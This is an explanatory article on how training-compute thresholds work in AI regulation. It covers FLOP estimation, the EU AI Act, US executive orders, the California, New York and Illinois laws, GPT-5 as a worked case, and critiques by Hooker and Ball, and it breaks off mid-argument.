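# Can training-compute thresholds constrain advanced AI? The laws, the regulators and the lobbying

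## What is a training-compute threshold?

A training-compute threshold is a legal line that sorts AI models by the amount of computation used to train them. Above the line, a developer has extra duties or, under stricter proposals, may not build the model at all. The European Union's AI Act sets the line at 10^25 operations, a one followed by twenty-five zeros. In the United States, Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump later revoked, set it ten times higher, at 10^26. Both measures target general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and especially frontier models, the most capable of their time. Lawmakers fear that such models could help people make weapons or break into computer systems, or could escape human control.

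### Counting the operations

An AI model consists mostly of parameters, numbers that training adjusts a little at a time as the model works through its data. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defines training compute as the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part.

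FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, operations per second, which measures how fast a chip or data centre works. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* likens FLOP to the distance a car has travelled and FLOP/s to its speed. Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100, a chip that performs up to 312 trillion operations per second. Running at full speed for a week, it performs 1.9 x 10^20 FLOP. At that rate, about a thousand A100s would need a year to reach the European threshold.

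Development has two main stages. Meta's Llama team, in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), describes pre-training as training at massive scale on a simple task such as predicting the next word, and post-training as later tuning that teaches the model to follow instructions and improves particular skills such as coding. Once the model is in use, each answer requires further computation, called inference. A single answer takes very little compute compared with a training run, but inference over the life of a popular product can use several orders of magnitude more compute than training. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the regimes now in place and finds none that attaches an obligation to inference.

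Sources differ on which operations to count. Published estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run. A recital of the EU AI Act (an explanatory passage in its preamble) also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler would leave these out, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1 percent to the compute when they wrote, and partly because other firms repeatedly fine-tune the same model, and each would have to measure the compute again.

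For a language model, anyone who knows two numbers can estimate the compute of pre-training:

training compute ≈ 6 x parameters x training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word. The 6 comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, and the reasoning behind it is short:

- To make a prediction, the model multiplies a number by each parameter and adds the result to a running sum. That is 2 operations per parameter for each token.
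- Training then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change. This takes about twice as much computation, so 4 more operations.
- Together that makes 6 operations per parameter per token. The estimate drops some smaller terms, which matter little in large models.

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta pre-trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta's own figure is 3.8 × 10^25. The formula is as accurate for two older models, OpenAI's GPT-3 and DeepMind's Chinchilla, whose sizes and compute appear in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022).

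| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | 6 x parameters x tokens | Published figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.15 x 10^23 | 3.14 x 10^23 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.34 trillion | 5.63 x 10^23 | 5.63 x 10^23 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.79 x 10^25 | 3.8 x 10^25 |

The close match is weak confirmation, because developers often calculate their published figures with this same formula. The hardware provides a separate check. Meta reports that it trained the model on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each performing about 400 trillion useful operations per second, or about 41 percent of its rated speed. At that rate, the cluster would need 67 days of uninterrupted work to perform 3.8 x 10^25 operations, which is a plausible length for a large training run.

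Llama 3.1 405B's training compute was almost four times the European threshold and a little over a third of the American one. To reach 10^26 FLOP on the same text, Meta would have had to train a model with more than a trillion parameters.

A model's advertised size can be a misleading guide to its training compute. Llama 3.1 405B is a "dense" model, which uses every parameter to process every token. Many other models use a "mixture of experts" design, which processes each token with only some of the parameters. *ÜberWeb* (2026) applies the same formula but counts only the parameters active for each token. A mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters may therefore have taken less compute to train than Llama 3.1 405B.

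### Why compute, and why beforehand

More training compute has tended to produce more capable models. A larger model can store more patterns, a larger body of text contains more patterns to learn, and training with either takes more compute. Kaplan and colleagues trained many language models of different sizes and recorded each one's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen. The loss fell along a smooth curve as compute grew, provided that model and data grew together. Their fitted curve implies that ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11 percent.

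Small drops in loss can still come with large gains on actual tasks, and some of these gains are abrupt. Early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until training compute reached about 2 x 10^22 FLOP, when scores jumped, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*.

Meta's models show the more usual pattern. The three Llama 3 models have 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. All were pre-trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens, so the largest took about fifty times the compute of the smallest. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, they scored 51.9, 68.0 and 73.8 percent. Meta used the largest model to improve the smaller ones during post-training, which if anything narrowed the gap in scores.

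Heim and Koessler call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk, because compute correlates only loosely with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. They argue for using it anyway, largely because of timing.

A rule about how developers train a model and guard it against theft during training has to apply before training starts, when there is no model to test. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) therefore ask for a definition that a regulator can apply "ex ante", before development. They concede that no rigorous method exists for predicting whether a planned model will have dangerous capabilities. Developers do, however, know in advance how much compute they will use, because it drives their costs.

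Meta, for example, knew its compute budget before it trained its model, and a regulator could have asked for the figure. Its team ran small experiments, none larger than 10^22 FLOP, and used them to work out which model would make the best use of 3.8 x 10^25 FLOP. They arrived at 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, and Meta then trained a model close to that. From the same experiments and its older Llama 2 models, the team also forecast the finished model's score on a reasoning test. The forecast was only slightly too low, but predicting a score on a known test is much easier than foreseeing an unknown danger.

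Another reason for lawmakers to use a compute threshold is that a high one excludes most universities and small firms without a list of exemptions, since few of them spend enough on one training run to reach it. *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* estimates that a run costs about $10 million at 10^25 FLOP and $104 million at 10^26, assuming H100 chips at $2 an hour running at 40 percent of their rated speed, plus 50 percent for failures and bugs. Jack Clark, who wrote it and co-founded the AI company Anthropic, thought the European threshold was low enough to cover more companies than its drafters expected.

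### Triggers and ceilings

A threshold can be a trigger or a ceiling, and much of the public argument about compute confuses the two. A trigger imposes duties, such as reporting or testing, on whoever crosses it. A ceiling is an amount of compute that developers may not exceed, or may exceed only with a licence.

A company that wants to train another Llama 3.1 405B would cross a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If the threshold is a trigger, the company can train the model but must notify the authorities, run tests and put safeguards in place. If it is a ceiling, the company cannot train the model without permission. Crossing a trigger does not by itself block a model, but it can lead to a restriction later if tests turn out badly and an agency has the power to act on them.

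The thresholds in the AI Act and in Biden's order are both triggers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines thresholds this way, as simple decision rules that subject those above a value to more regulatory scrutiny than those below it. Ceilings so far exist only in proposals, mostly for international treaties. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) surveys eight of these proposals. Four give figures, and the levels at which they would prohibit training range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Two of the four would have prohibited Llama 3.1 405B, and the other two would have put it under licensing or monitoring, which starts at 10^25 FLOP in both. Licensing belongs with the ceilings because an authority can stop a training run by refusing a licence, although the survey groups it with monitoring as "regulated" activity.

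*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, contains both devices. It would have an international authority monitor every training run above 10^22 FLOP, and it would ban further training of existing models above 10^23. The monitoring trigger also acts partly as a control, because runs above it may use only training methods on an approved list.

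*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which argues for a worldwide "pause button", blurs the two. It makes its case for compute under the heading of pause thresholds and presents the AI Act and the former US order as precedents. They are precedents for counting FLOP, but neither one pauses training.

### From proposal to law

The earliest prominent proposals leaned towards ceilings, and some came from the industry. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked Congress for a new agency to license the development of large-scale models, Quartz reported. The following week he and two co-founders published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, which called for an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect and audit any effort above an unspecified threshold of capability or of resources such as compute.

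That July, Anderljung and colleagues, twenty-four authors from AI companies, universities and think tanks, discussed several ways to define a frontier model in law and gave a specific number, 10^26 FLOP, as an example of a simple definition. They said they had no definite recommendation. They also described a more modest use for the figure, as a level below which developers could have a blanket exemption, so that small and academic groups would know for certain that the rules did not apply to them. For models above it, they considered measures ranging from registration and reporting to licences for deployment and perhaps for development.

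Others proposed a different threshold and would have placed the duty on different firms. In October 2023, Egan and Heim proposed in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that firms renting out computing power be required to identify their largest customers, starting at about the amount of compute used to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model.

On October 30 of that year, Executive Order 14110 became the first government measure to contain a compute threshold. It used 10^26 FLOP, the July paper's example. The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024 with the lower figure. California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill with a compute threshold, but the governor vetoed it. The executive order is no longer in force, but by 2025 its 10^26 FLOP threshold had become a standard line for additional scrutiny, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation,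 an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). Governments adopted the reporting and testing proposed in 2023, but not the licences.

Developers, agencies and safety advocates have argued over these thresholds ever since. Developers are the companies that train frontier models. Agencies, such as the European Commission's AI Office, have to apply the rules to developers. Safety advocates campaign for binding rules on advanced AI because of its severe risks.

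Their disputes concern three questions. The first is whether the number is a good target, given how loosely compute tracks danger and how quickly training methods improve. The second is whether anyone can enforce it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the existing regimes rely on figures the developers report themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them. The third is who shaped the rules, which goes back to the beginning, when employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft helped write the paper that offered 10^26 as an example.

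## Which laws use a compute threshold?

Four laws now use training compute to decide which developers have duties: the EU's AI Act and state laws in California, New York and Illinois. Executive Order 14110 and California's SB 1047 also did, but neither is in force. In Europe, passing the threshold is treated as evidence that a model is highly capable, and the developer may argue that it isn't. Developers can't make that argument under the state laws, because compute is part of the definition of a regulated model. The state laws also have a second test, based on the company's revenue.

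### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to models "with systemic risk". Article 51 puts a model in that category if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The act presumes that a model has these capabilities once its cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. In *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the European Commission called this figure an initial threshold and said that only a handful of companies were then developing models in the category.

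Article 52 sets out the procedure. A provider, the act's term for a company that develops a model and places it on the European market, must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. A company planning a very large run therefore has to give notice before the run is over. It may argue in its notification that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the systemic-risk category.

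The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientific experts. Annex XIII, reproduced on the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act, lists what the Commission must consider: the number of parameters, the size and quality of the data, the compute, the kinds of input and output the model handles, benchmark results, and the number of users. A company that reached the frontier with 8 x 10^24 FLOP could therefore have the same duties as one that used ten times as much.

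A larger group of general-purpose models falls below the systemic-risk category and has lighter duties. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 use 10^23 FLOP as a marker for this group, together with the ability to generate language, images or video. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), by the law firm DLA Piper, explains that a model below 10^23 FLOP may still qualify if it is general enough, and that a model above it may fall outside the group. Providers in this group must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

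For a model with systemic risk, Article 55 adds four duties:

- The provider must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm.
- It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at the level of the whole Union.
- It must track serious incidents and report them, with possible remedies, to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay.
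- It must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and attack.

The second of these duties requires more than disclosure, because a provider that finds a serious risk and publishes it has not yet complied. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the Commission's powers to enforce the duties took effect on 2 August 2026 and include fines of up to 3 percent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The percentage is the higher figure for turnovers above 500 million euros, so a company with a turnover of 10 billion euros could be fined up to 300 million.

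The 2025 guidelines on the act also use a compute threshold to determine who is responsible when one company modifies another's model. The second company becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with 3.8 x 10^25 FLOP, so a company would have to use more than about 1.3 x 10^25 FLOP modifying it to become a provider. That is above the threshold for systemic risk, and ordinary fine-tuning uses far less.

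### Biden's order and SB 1047

Executive Order 14110, published in the *Federal Register* on 1 November 2023, applied to models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Including integer operations, which work on whole numbers, meant that developers could not escape the rule by switching number formats. The order set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, because its drafters worried about engineered pathogens.

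The order required only reporting. Developers had to tell the federal government what they were training or planning to train, how they protected the model's weights (the learned parameters, which a thief could copy and run), and how the model did in adversarial tests. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report. The threshold for clusters was a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second, enough to perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days. Developers did not have to pass the tests, and the order set no penalty of its own.

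*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) finds that the order doesn't say whether compute spent on fine-tuning counts towards its 10^26 threshold, whereas the AI Act's preamble explicitly includes it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the question had much practical importance. His own Executive Order 14409, the subject of the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, uses classified benchmarking to identify the models it covers.

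SB 1047, which would have gone much further, passed California's legislature in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, calculated at average cloud prices when training began. At the prices Clark assumed, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs $104 million, so the compute and cost thresholds would at first have covered nearly the same models. As computing became cheaper, a run of that size would have cost less than $100 million, and the bill would no longer have covered it.

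Before training a model, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol, protection against theft, and the means to shut the model down completely. Before release, the bill would have required the developer to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as a chemical attack with mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. The bill would also have required annual independent audits from 2026.

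For violations that caused death, injury, damage or an imminent threat to public safety, a court could have imposed a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For the cheapest model the bill covered, the maximum would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

SB 1047 used its compute threshold to trigger obligations. Developers would not have needed a licence to train a model above 10^26 FLOP, and they could have released it if they judged it safe enough. But the bill would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, so crossing the threshold could eventually have led to a prohibition. The law that California enacted a year later has no such ban.

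### California, New York and Illinois

Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, introduced SB 53, a bill focused on transparency, in 2025 (MultiState, *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*). Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

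The law also defines two kinds of company. A frontier developer is one that has trained or begun to train a frontier model, and has itself used or intends to use that much compute. A large frontier developer is one that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue. A large company that trains only small models therefore has no duties, a start-up that trains a model with 2 x 10^26 FLOP has a few, and a large company that trains such a model has all of them.

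The rules differ for companies that modify other developers' models. Suppose a developer releases the weights of a model it trained with 1.2 x 10^26 FLOP, and a second company trains it further. Under the European guidelines, the second company takes on a provider's duties once it has used more than 4 x 10^25 FLOP. SB 1047 would have covered the modified model at 3 x 10^25 FLOP, if the extra training cost more than $10 million. SB 53 counts only the compute a company uses itself, so the second company becomes a frontier developer only when its own training passes 10^26 FLOP. Until then, nobody has to report on the modified version under SB 53.

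All frontier developers in California must publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, covering, for example, its intended uses and restrictions. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or punish employees who disclose a serious danger. *California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, certain crimes or cyberattacks committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control.

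The main additional duty for large frontier developers is to publish a "frontier AI framework", update it every year and follow it. In the framework, the company must explain how it decides whether a model is capable enough to pose a catastrophic risk and what it does in that case, but it chooses both the method and the response. It must also send the state regular summaries of its risk assessments for models it uses internally. In its transparency reports, it must summarise its risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part.

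SB 53 therefore creates some obligations beyond publishing documents, but the developer writes their content. Releasing a model that fails a certain test breaks the law only if the company promised in its framework to withhold such a model. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers and is at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.01% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue. A smaller frontier developer that fails to publish its transparency report also breaks the law, but faces no civil penalty under this provision.

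The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature first passed had a compute-spending test of more than $100 million alongside the 10^26 threshold. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that amendments then replaced much of the text with California's. The $500 million revenue test replaced the compute-based definition of a large developer. The amendments also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of what they had been, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely*. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and later ones up to $3 million instead of $30 million. The original maximums equaled the SB 1047 penalties for a model costing $100 million.

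The change from compute spending to revenue affects laboratories with rich investors and few customers, which might spend several hundred million dollars on training in a year and still have little revenue. The original RAISE Act would have treated such a laboratory as a large developer. Under the amended act it is a frontier developer, which must file transparency and incident reports but does not have to publish a framework. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use, host or build applications on someone else's model have no duties under the act.

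New York's amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, as Illinois's law will, while California allows 15 days (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

Illinois followed in the summer of 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. It largely tracks the laws of California and New York, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), and adds the first American requirement for independent audits. Each year, a developer with revenue above $500 million must hire an outside auditor to check whether it has complied with the act's framework requirements. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and a summary and redacted report must be published within 30 days, according to *IL AI Safety Measures Act*, a guide by the software distributor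 Carahsoft. The guide lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

This kind of audit can catch a company that breaks its own rules, but it is a weaker check on a company whose rules are lax, because the company writes the framework itself. Incident reporting, whistleblower protection and a registration duty for large developers begin on 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

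### GPT-5 in Europe and in California

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and has not published its training compute. A figure of 6.6 x 10^25 FLOP is attributed to Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the compute of AI models. That would put GPT-5 well above the European threshold and at two thirds of the Californian one.

Epoch's estimates of training compute need a wide margin of error. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch argues that OpenAI probably used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it had found ways to get more out of post-training on a smaller model. But Epoch's list *Models over 1e25 FLOP* puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 x 10^25 FLOP, slightly below its figure for GPT-5. These cannot both be right, though Epoch labels its GPT-4.5 estimate "low-precision". Epoch also tested its method of inferring compute from benchmark scores, using models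 whose compute it knew. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and sometimes by as much as 5.

Errors of that size would not change the European result, because GPT-5 would fall below 10^25 only if the true figure were less than a sixth of the estimate. But GPT-5 would pass 10^26 if the true figure were about one and a half times the estimate. The legal count may also be higher than Epoch's, which covers only the final training run. For example, the AI Act's preamble includes the generation of synthetic training data, and OpenAI may have used a larger model to produce some of that data for GPT-5.

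#### The duties in the EU

If GPT-5's training compute was 6.6 x 10^25 FLOP, the AI Act presumes that it is a model with systemic risk. OpenAI must then notify the Commission, meet all four duties of Article 55, and provide the documentation and training-data summary required for any general-purpose model. OpenAI could try to rebut the presumption, but this would be hard because GPT-5, on its release, ranked first of the 136 models on the capability index that accompanies Epoch's entry for *GPT-5*. Even if the compute figure is far too high, the Commission could designate GPT-5 as a model with systemic risk based on its capabilities.

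Nearly all these duties apply to each model separately. If OpenAI released a second model above 10^25 FLOP, it would have to notify the regulator about that model, evaluate it and secure it too. The copyright policy is an exception, because one policy can cover the whole company. OpenAI's turnover determines the maximum fine but not which duties apply.

GPT-5's release date also affected when OpenAI had to comply. The duties apply immediately to models placed on the European market on or after 2 August 2025, but providers of older models have until August 2027. OpenAI would also have had until then if it had released GPT-5 a week earlier.

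#### The duties in California

With the same compute, GPT-5 is not a frontier model under SB 53, so the duties tied to frontier models do not apply to it. OpenAI would not have to publish a transparency report for a new version of GPT-5 that stayed below 10^26 operations, or report a critical safety incident that involved only GPT-5. The original release needed no transparency report regardless of its compute, because it came before the law took effect. California has no procedure for designating a model below the threshold as a frontier model, however capable it is.

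OpenAI may still be a frontier developer because of another model, possibly GPT-4.5. Epoch's list puts GPT-4.5 below 10^26 FLOP, but Epoch's essay on GPT-5 uses a rough figure of $200 million for GPT-4.5's pre-training cost, which would buy almost 2 x 10^26 FLOP at Clark's prices. Epoch also expected GPT-6 to take more compute than GPT-4.5. A single model above the threshold would make OpenAI a large frontier developer, because its revenue is far above $500 million.

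In that case OpenAI has the duties that California places on the developer rather than on a particular model. It must publish and follow a framework, send the state its summaries of risks from internal use, and give employees an anonymous way to report dangers. These duties continue whatever the size of its next model. They do not bring GPT-5 under the law, because the framework has to cover only frontier models, though OpenAI could include GPT-5 voluntarily.

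Far fewer models exceed the higher threshold than the lower one. Epoch's list, compiled around the middle of 2025, contains 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP. It gives numerical estimates for 25 of them, and only two of those exceed 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, for which the estimate is more speculative.

### The instruments side by side

The last column follows the dates set in the laws themselves.

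| Instrument | Threshold (operations) | What counts | Second condition | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25, as a rebuttable presumption | Pre-training, fine-tuning, synthetic data generation | None; the Commission can also designate models below the threshold | Notify, evaluate, mitigate risks, report incidents, secure the model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
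| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Training; fine-tuning unclear | None | Report training plans, security measures and test results | None in the order | Revoked 20 January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26; 3 x 10^25 for fine-tuning a covered model | Training or fine-tuning, counted separately | Compute cost above $100 million; above $10 million for fine-tuning | Safety protocol, shutdown capability, audits, no release at unreasonable risk | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | Vetoed September 2024 |
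| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, other material modifications | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | All: transparency and incident reports. Large: published framework, summaries of internal risks | $1 million per violation, large developers only | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 | Training compute; model definition follows California's | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Similar to California's, with incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
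| Illinois SB 315 | Largely tracks California and New York | Largely tracks California and New York | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Similar to New York's, plus annual independent audits | $1 million, then $3 million | Enacted; first duties 1 January 2027, framework and audits 1 January 2028 |

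## Why count compute instead of testing for danger?

Industry and governments mostly agree that AI law should single out the most advanced systems, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, but they define that group differently. Lawmakers worry about what a model can do, but the laws in force count the operations used to train it. Testing for dangerous abilities requires a finished model, someone competent to run the test, and a way of deciding which models to test, even if it sounds like the better rule. The main defenders of compute thresholds accept that operations are a poor measure of danger, but see the thresholds as an easy way to choose whom to examine.

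### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler argue for counting compute because it is linked to risk, though they admit the link is loose. Larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks. The risk a capable model adds also depends on factors such as how many people want to misuse it, whether it helps defenders as much as attackers, and how well institutions cope with an attack. But more capable models attract more users, who rely on them more heavily, so their failures do more damage.

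The rest of the argument for compute is practical. Compute is a single number that developers know in advance, and it is hard to reduce without making the model worse. With a given design and training method, fewer operations produce a weaker model, whereas a developer could make a model do badly on a particular benchmark and keep the underlying ability. Better methods give the same capability for less compute, but Heim and Koessler regard that as ordinary progress, not evasion. The distinction matters less to a regulator, because a model below the threshold goes unexamined either way.

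One potential advantage of compute thresholds is that outsiders could in principle check a developer's figure. A cloud company that rents out chips can see how much computation a customer used without seeing the model's design or training data, so it could confirm the figure without exposing trade secrets. Checking is harder when the developer owns its data centres, and current regimes rely on self-reported figures.

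Finally, the cost of large runs keeps small developers below the threshold, though this protection weakens as hardware improves. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million, somewhat less than Clark's estimate. They also cite a finding that the computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles about every 2.1 years. At that rate, the $70 million run would cost $7 million after seven years.

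*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article by Matteo Pistillo, Suzanne Van Arsdale, Heim and Christoph Winter, gives much the same list of advantages, but Heim co-wrote both papers, so it is not independent support. It also suggests that where no statute sets a threshold, a court deciding whether a developer could have foreseen a harm might treat a very large training run as one sign that the developer should have.

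Both papers give thresholds a limited role. The article calls a threshold "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". Heim and Koessler rely on the general rule that cruder measures should trigger less burdensome and less final duties. Notification, testing and risk assessment can depend on compute alone. So can a few precautions, such as guarding the weights against theft, as long as the developer may relax them once tests show that the model is harmless. Test results should determine which safeguards the model needs in the long run. The US Environmental Protection Agency similarly does a full ecological risk assessment only if the concentration of a contaminant passes a set level.

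In a scheme like this, a false alarm leads to a round of unnecessary tests, while a miss means that nobody examines the model. A good filter can therefore produce a fair number of false alarms, as long as it has few misses. Some of the best-known objections to compute thresholds are about false alarms, or about using compute to measure risk, which defenders of the thresholds don't propose.

### Hooker's objections

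The computer scientist Sara Hooker published the most detailed critique of compute thresholds, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, in July 2024. She concludes that the thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly.

In one of her examples, two models were trained with the same amount of compute, but only one has had safety training. A compute threshold treats them alike, although the one without safety training is much more dangerous. Compute therefore can't serve as a measure of risk, but it can still serve as a filter that sends both models to be tested, and the tests should reveal the difference.

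Hooker also complains that no government has justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number. No scientific finding shows that danger begins at either. A threshold used as a risk measure would need such a finding, but one used as a filter only has to be low enough to include the models of concern and high enough that the agency can handle the number of models above it. She is right, though, that the policies don't offer that justification either.

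Her point about prediction supports arguments both for and against thresholds. Scaling laws predict loss fairly well but are much less reliable for particular skills. Code generation has improved predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute, while other skills have improved erratically. Many of the published laws rest on fewer than a hundred data points, because each one requires training a model. These limits undermine the claim that a given danger appears at a given number of operations, but they also strengthen the case for inspecting the largest models early, since nobody can say in advance what they will be able to do.

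Small models are a more serious problem, because a compute filter misses them. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, the best score for models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to 77 percent in two years. Hooker notes that Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than twenty times as many parameters.

These comparisons use parameter counts, but the laws set thresholds in operations. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, which took about 7 x 10^23 FLOP by the usual formula. That is more than twice the compute used to train GPT-3, for a model less than a twentieth of its size. So the apparent gains of small models over large ones come partly from longer training, which adds to the compute that a threshold measures. The rest comes from better data and methods, which a threshold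 doesn't measure.

Some harms occur in models far below any threshold. Hooker mentions toxic text and leaks of private training data, which get worse with scale but already occur in much smaller models. Heim and Koessler agree, and would deal with bias, copyright and privacy through rules for all general-purpose models or for particular uses. Nobody in this debate proposes making compute the only rule in AI law, and these harms are a good argument against doing so.

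#### Models that are not chatbots

Language models take far more compute to train than most models for images or biology, so a single threshold misses specialised models almost entirely. Biden's order tried to solve this with a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained primarily on biological sequences. Hooker reports that one protein model, xTrimoPGLM, had already exceeded this threshold by a factor of six, and that such models did not appear clearly riskier than earlier ones. A developer could also avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training set. Galactica, a science model with 120 billion parameters, can work with biological sequences although they were not its main training data.

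This objection undermines the filter itself, because the lower threshold produced both false alarms and misses. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether compute thresholds make sense in biology at all. Specialised biological tools need roughly a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to cover them would also cover many small laboratories. Data quality also matters much more for these tools, and researchers have hardly studied how the tools' abilities grow with compute.

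Models that serve many languages need more compute to reach the same ability in each one, so they cross a threshold sooner than an English-only model of equal skill. This is a milder kind of false alarm, but it is unfair because it puts the extra cost on developers who try to serve more people.

#### What goes into the count

A filter needs a clear count because the count determines who has duties. Hooker lists cases the rules left open, such as an ensemble, in which a developer trains several models separately and then combines them. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that counting only the final training run, without repeated computations and abandoned branches, would let developers hide much of their work. Lawmakers can close these gaps, but doing so turns a simple number into an accounting standard.

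Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one that moves. Regulators would rank each year's models on an index that combines compute with tests for the risks the government cares about, and examine the top 5 to 10 percent. The EU sets its poverty line in a similar way, at 60 percent of median income, so it moves as incomes do. An agency with few staff could predict how many models it would have to examine. But a developer planning a model could not know whether it would be examined, because that depends on test results and on what rivals release. Hooker's index would probably be a better guide to risk, but regulators would lose the early warning that made compute attractive.

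### Ball's objection: a cost that firms want to cut

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, made a different argument in April 2024 in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*. He starts from the idea of legibility in James C. Scott's book *Seeing Like a State*. States impose simple measures on a complicated reality so that they can govern it. Revolutionary France, for example, replaced many different local weights with the kilogram. Ball argues that chatbots took governments by surprise, and that counting operations quickly made AI legible to them.

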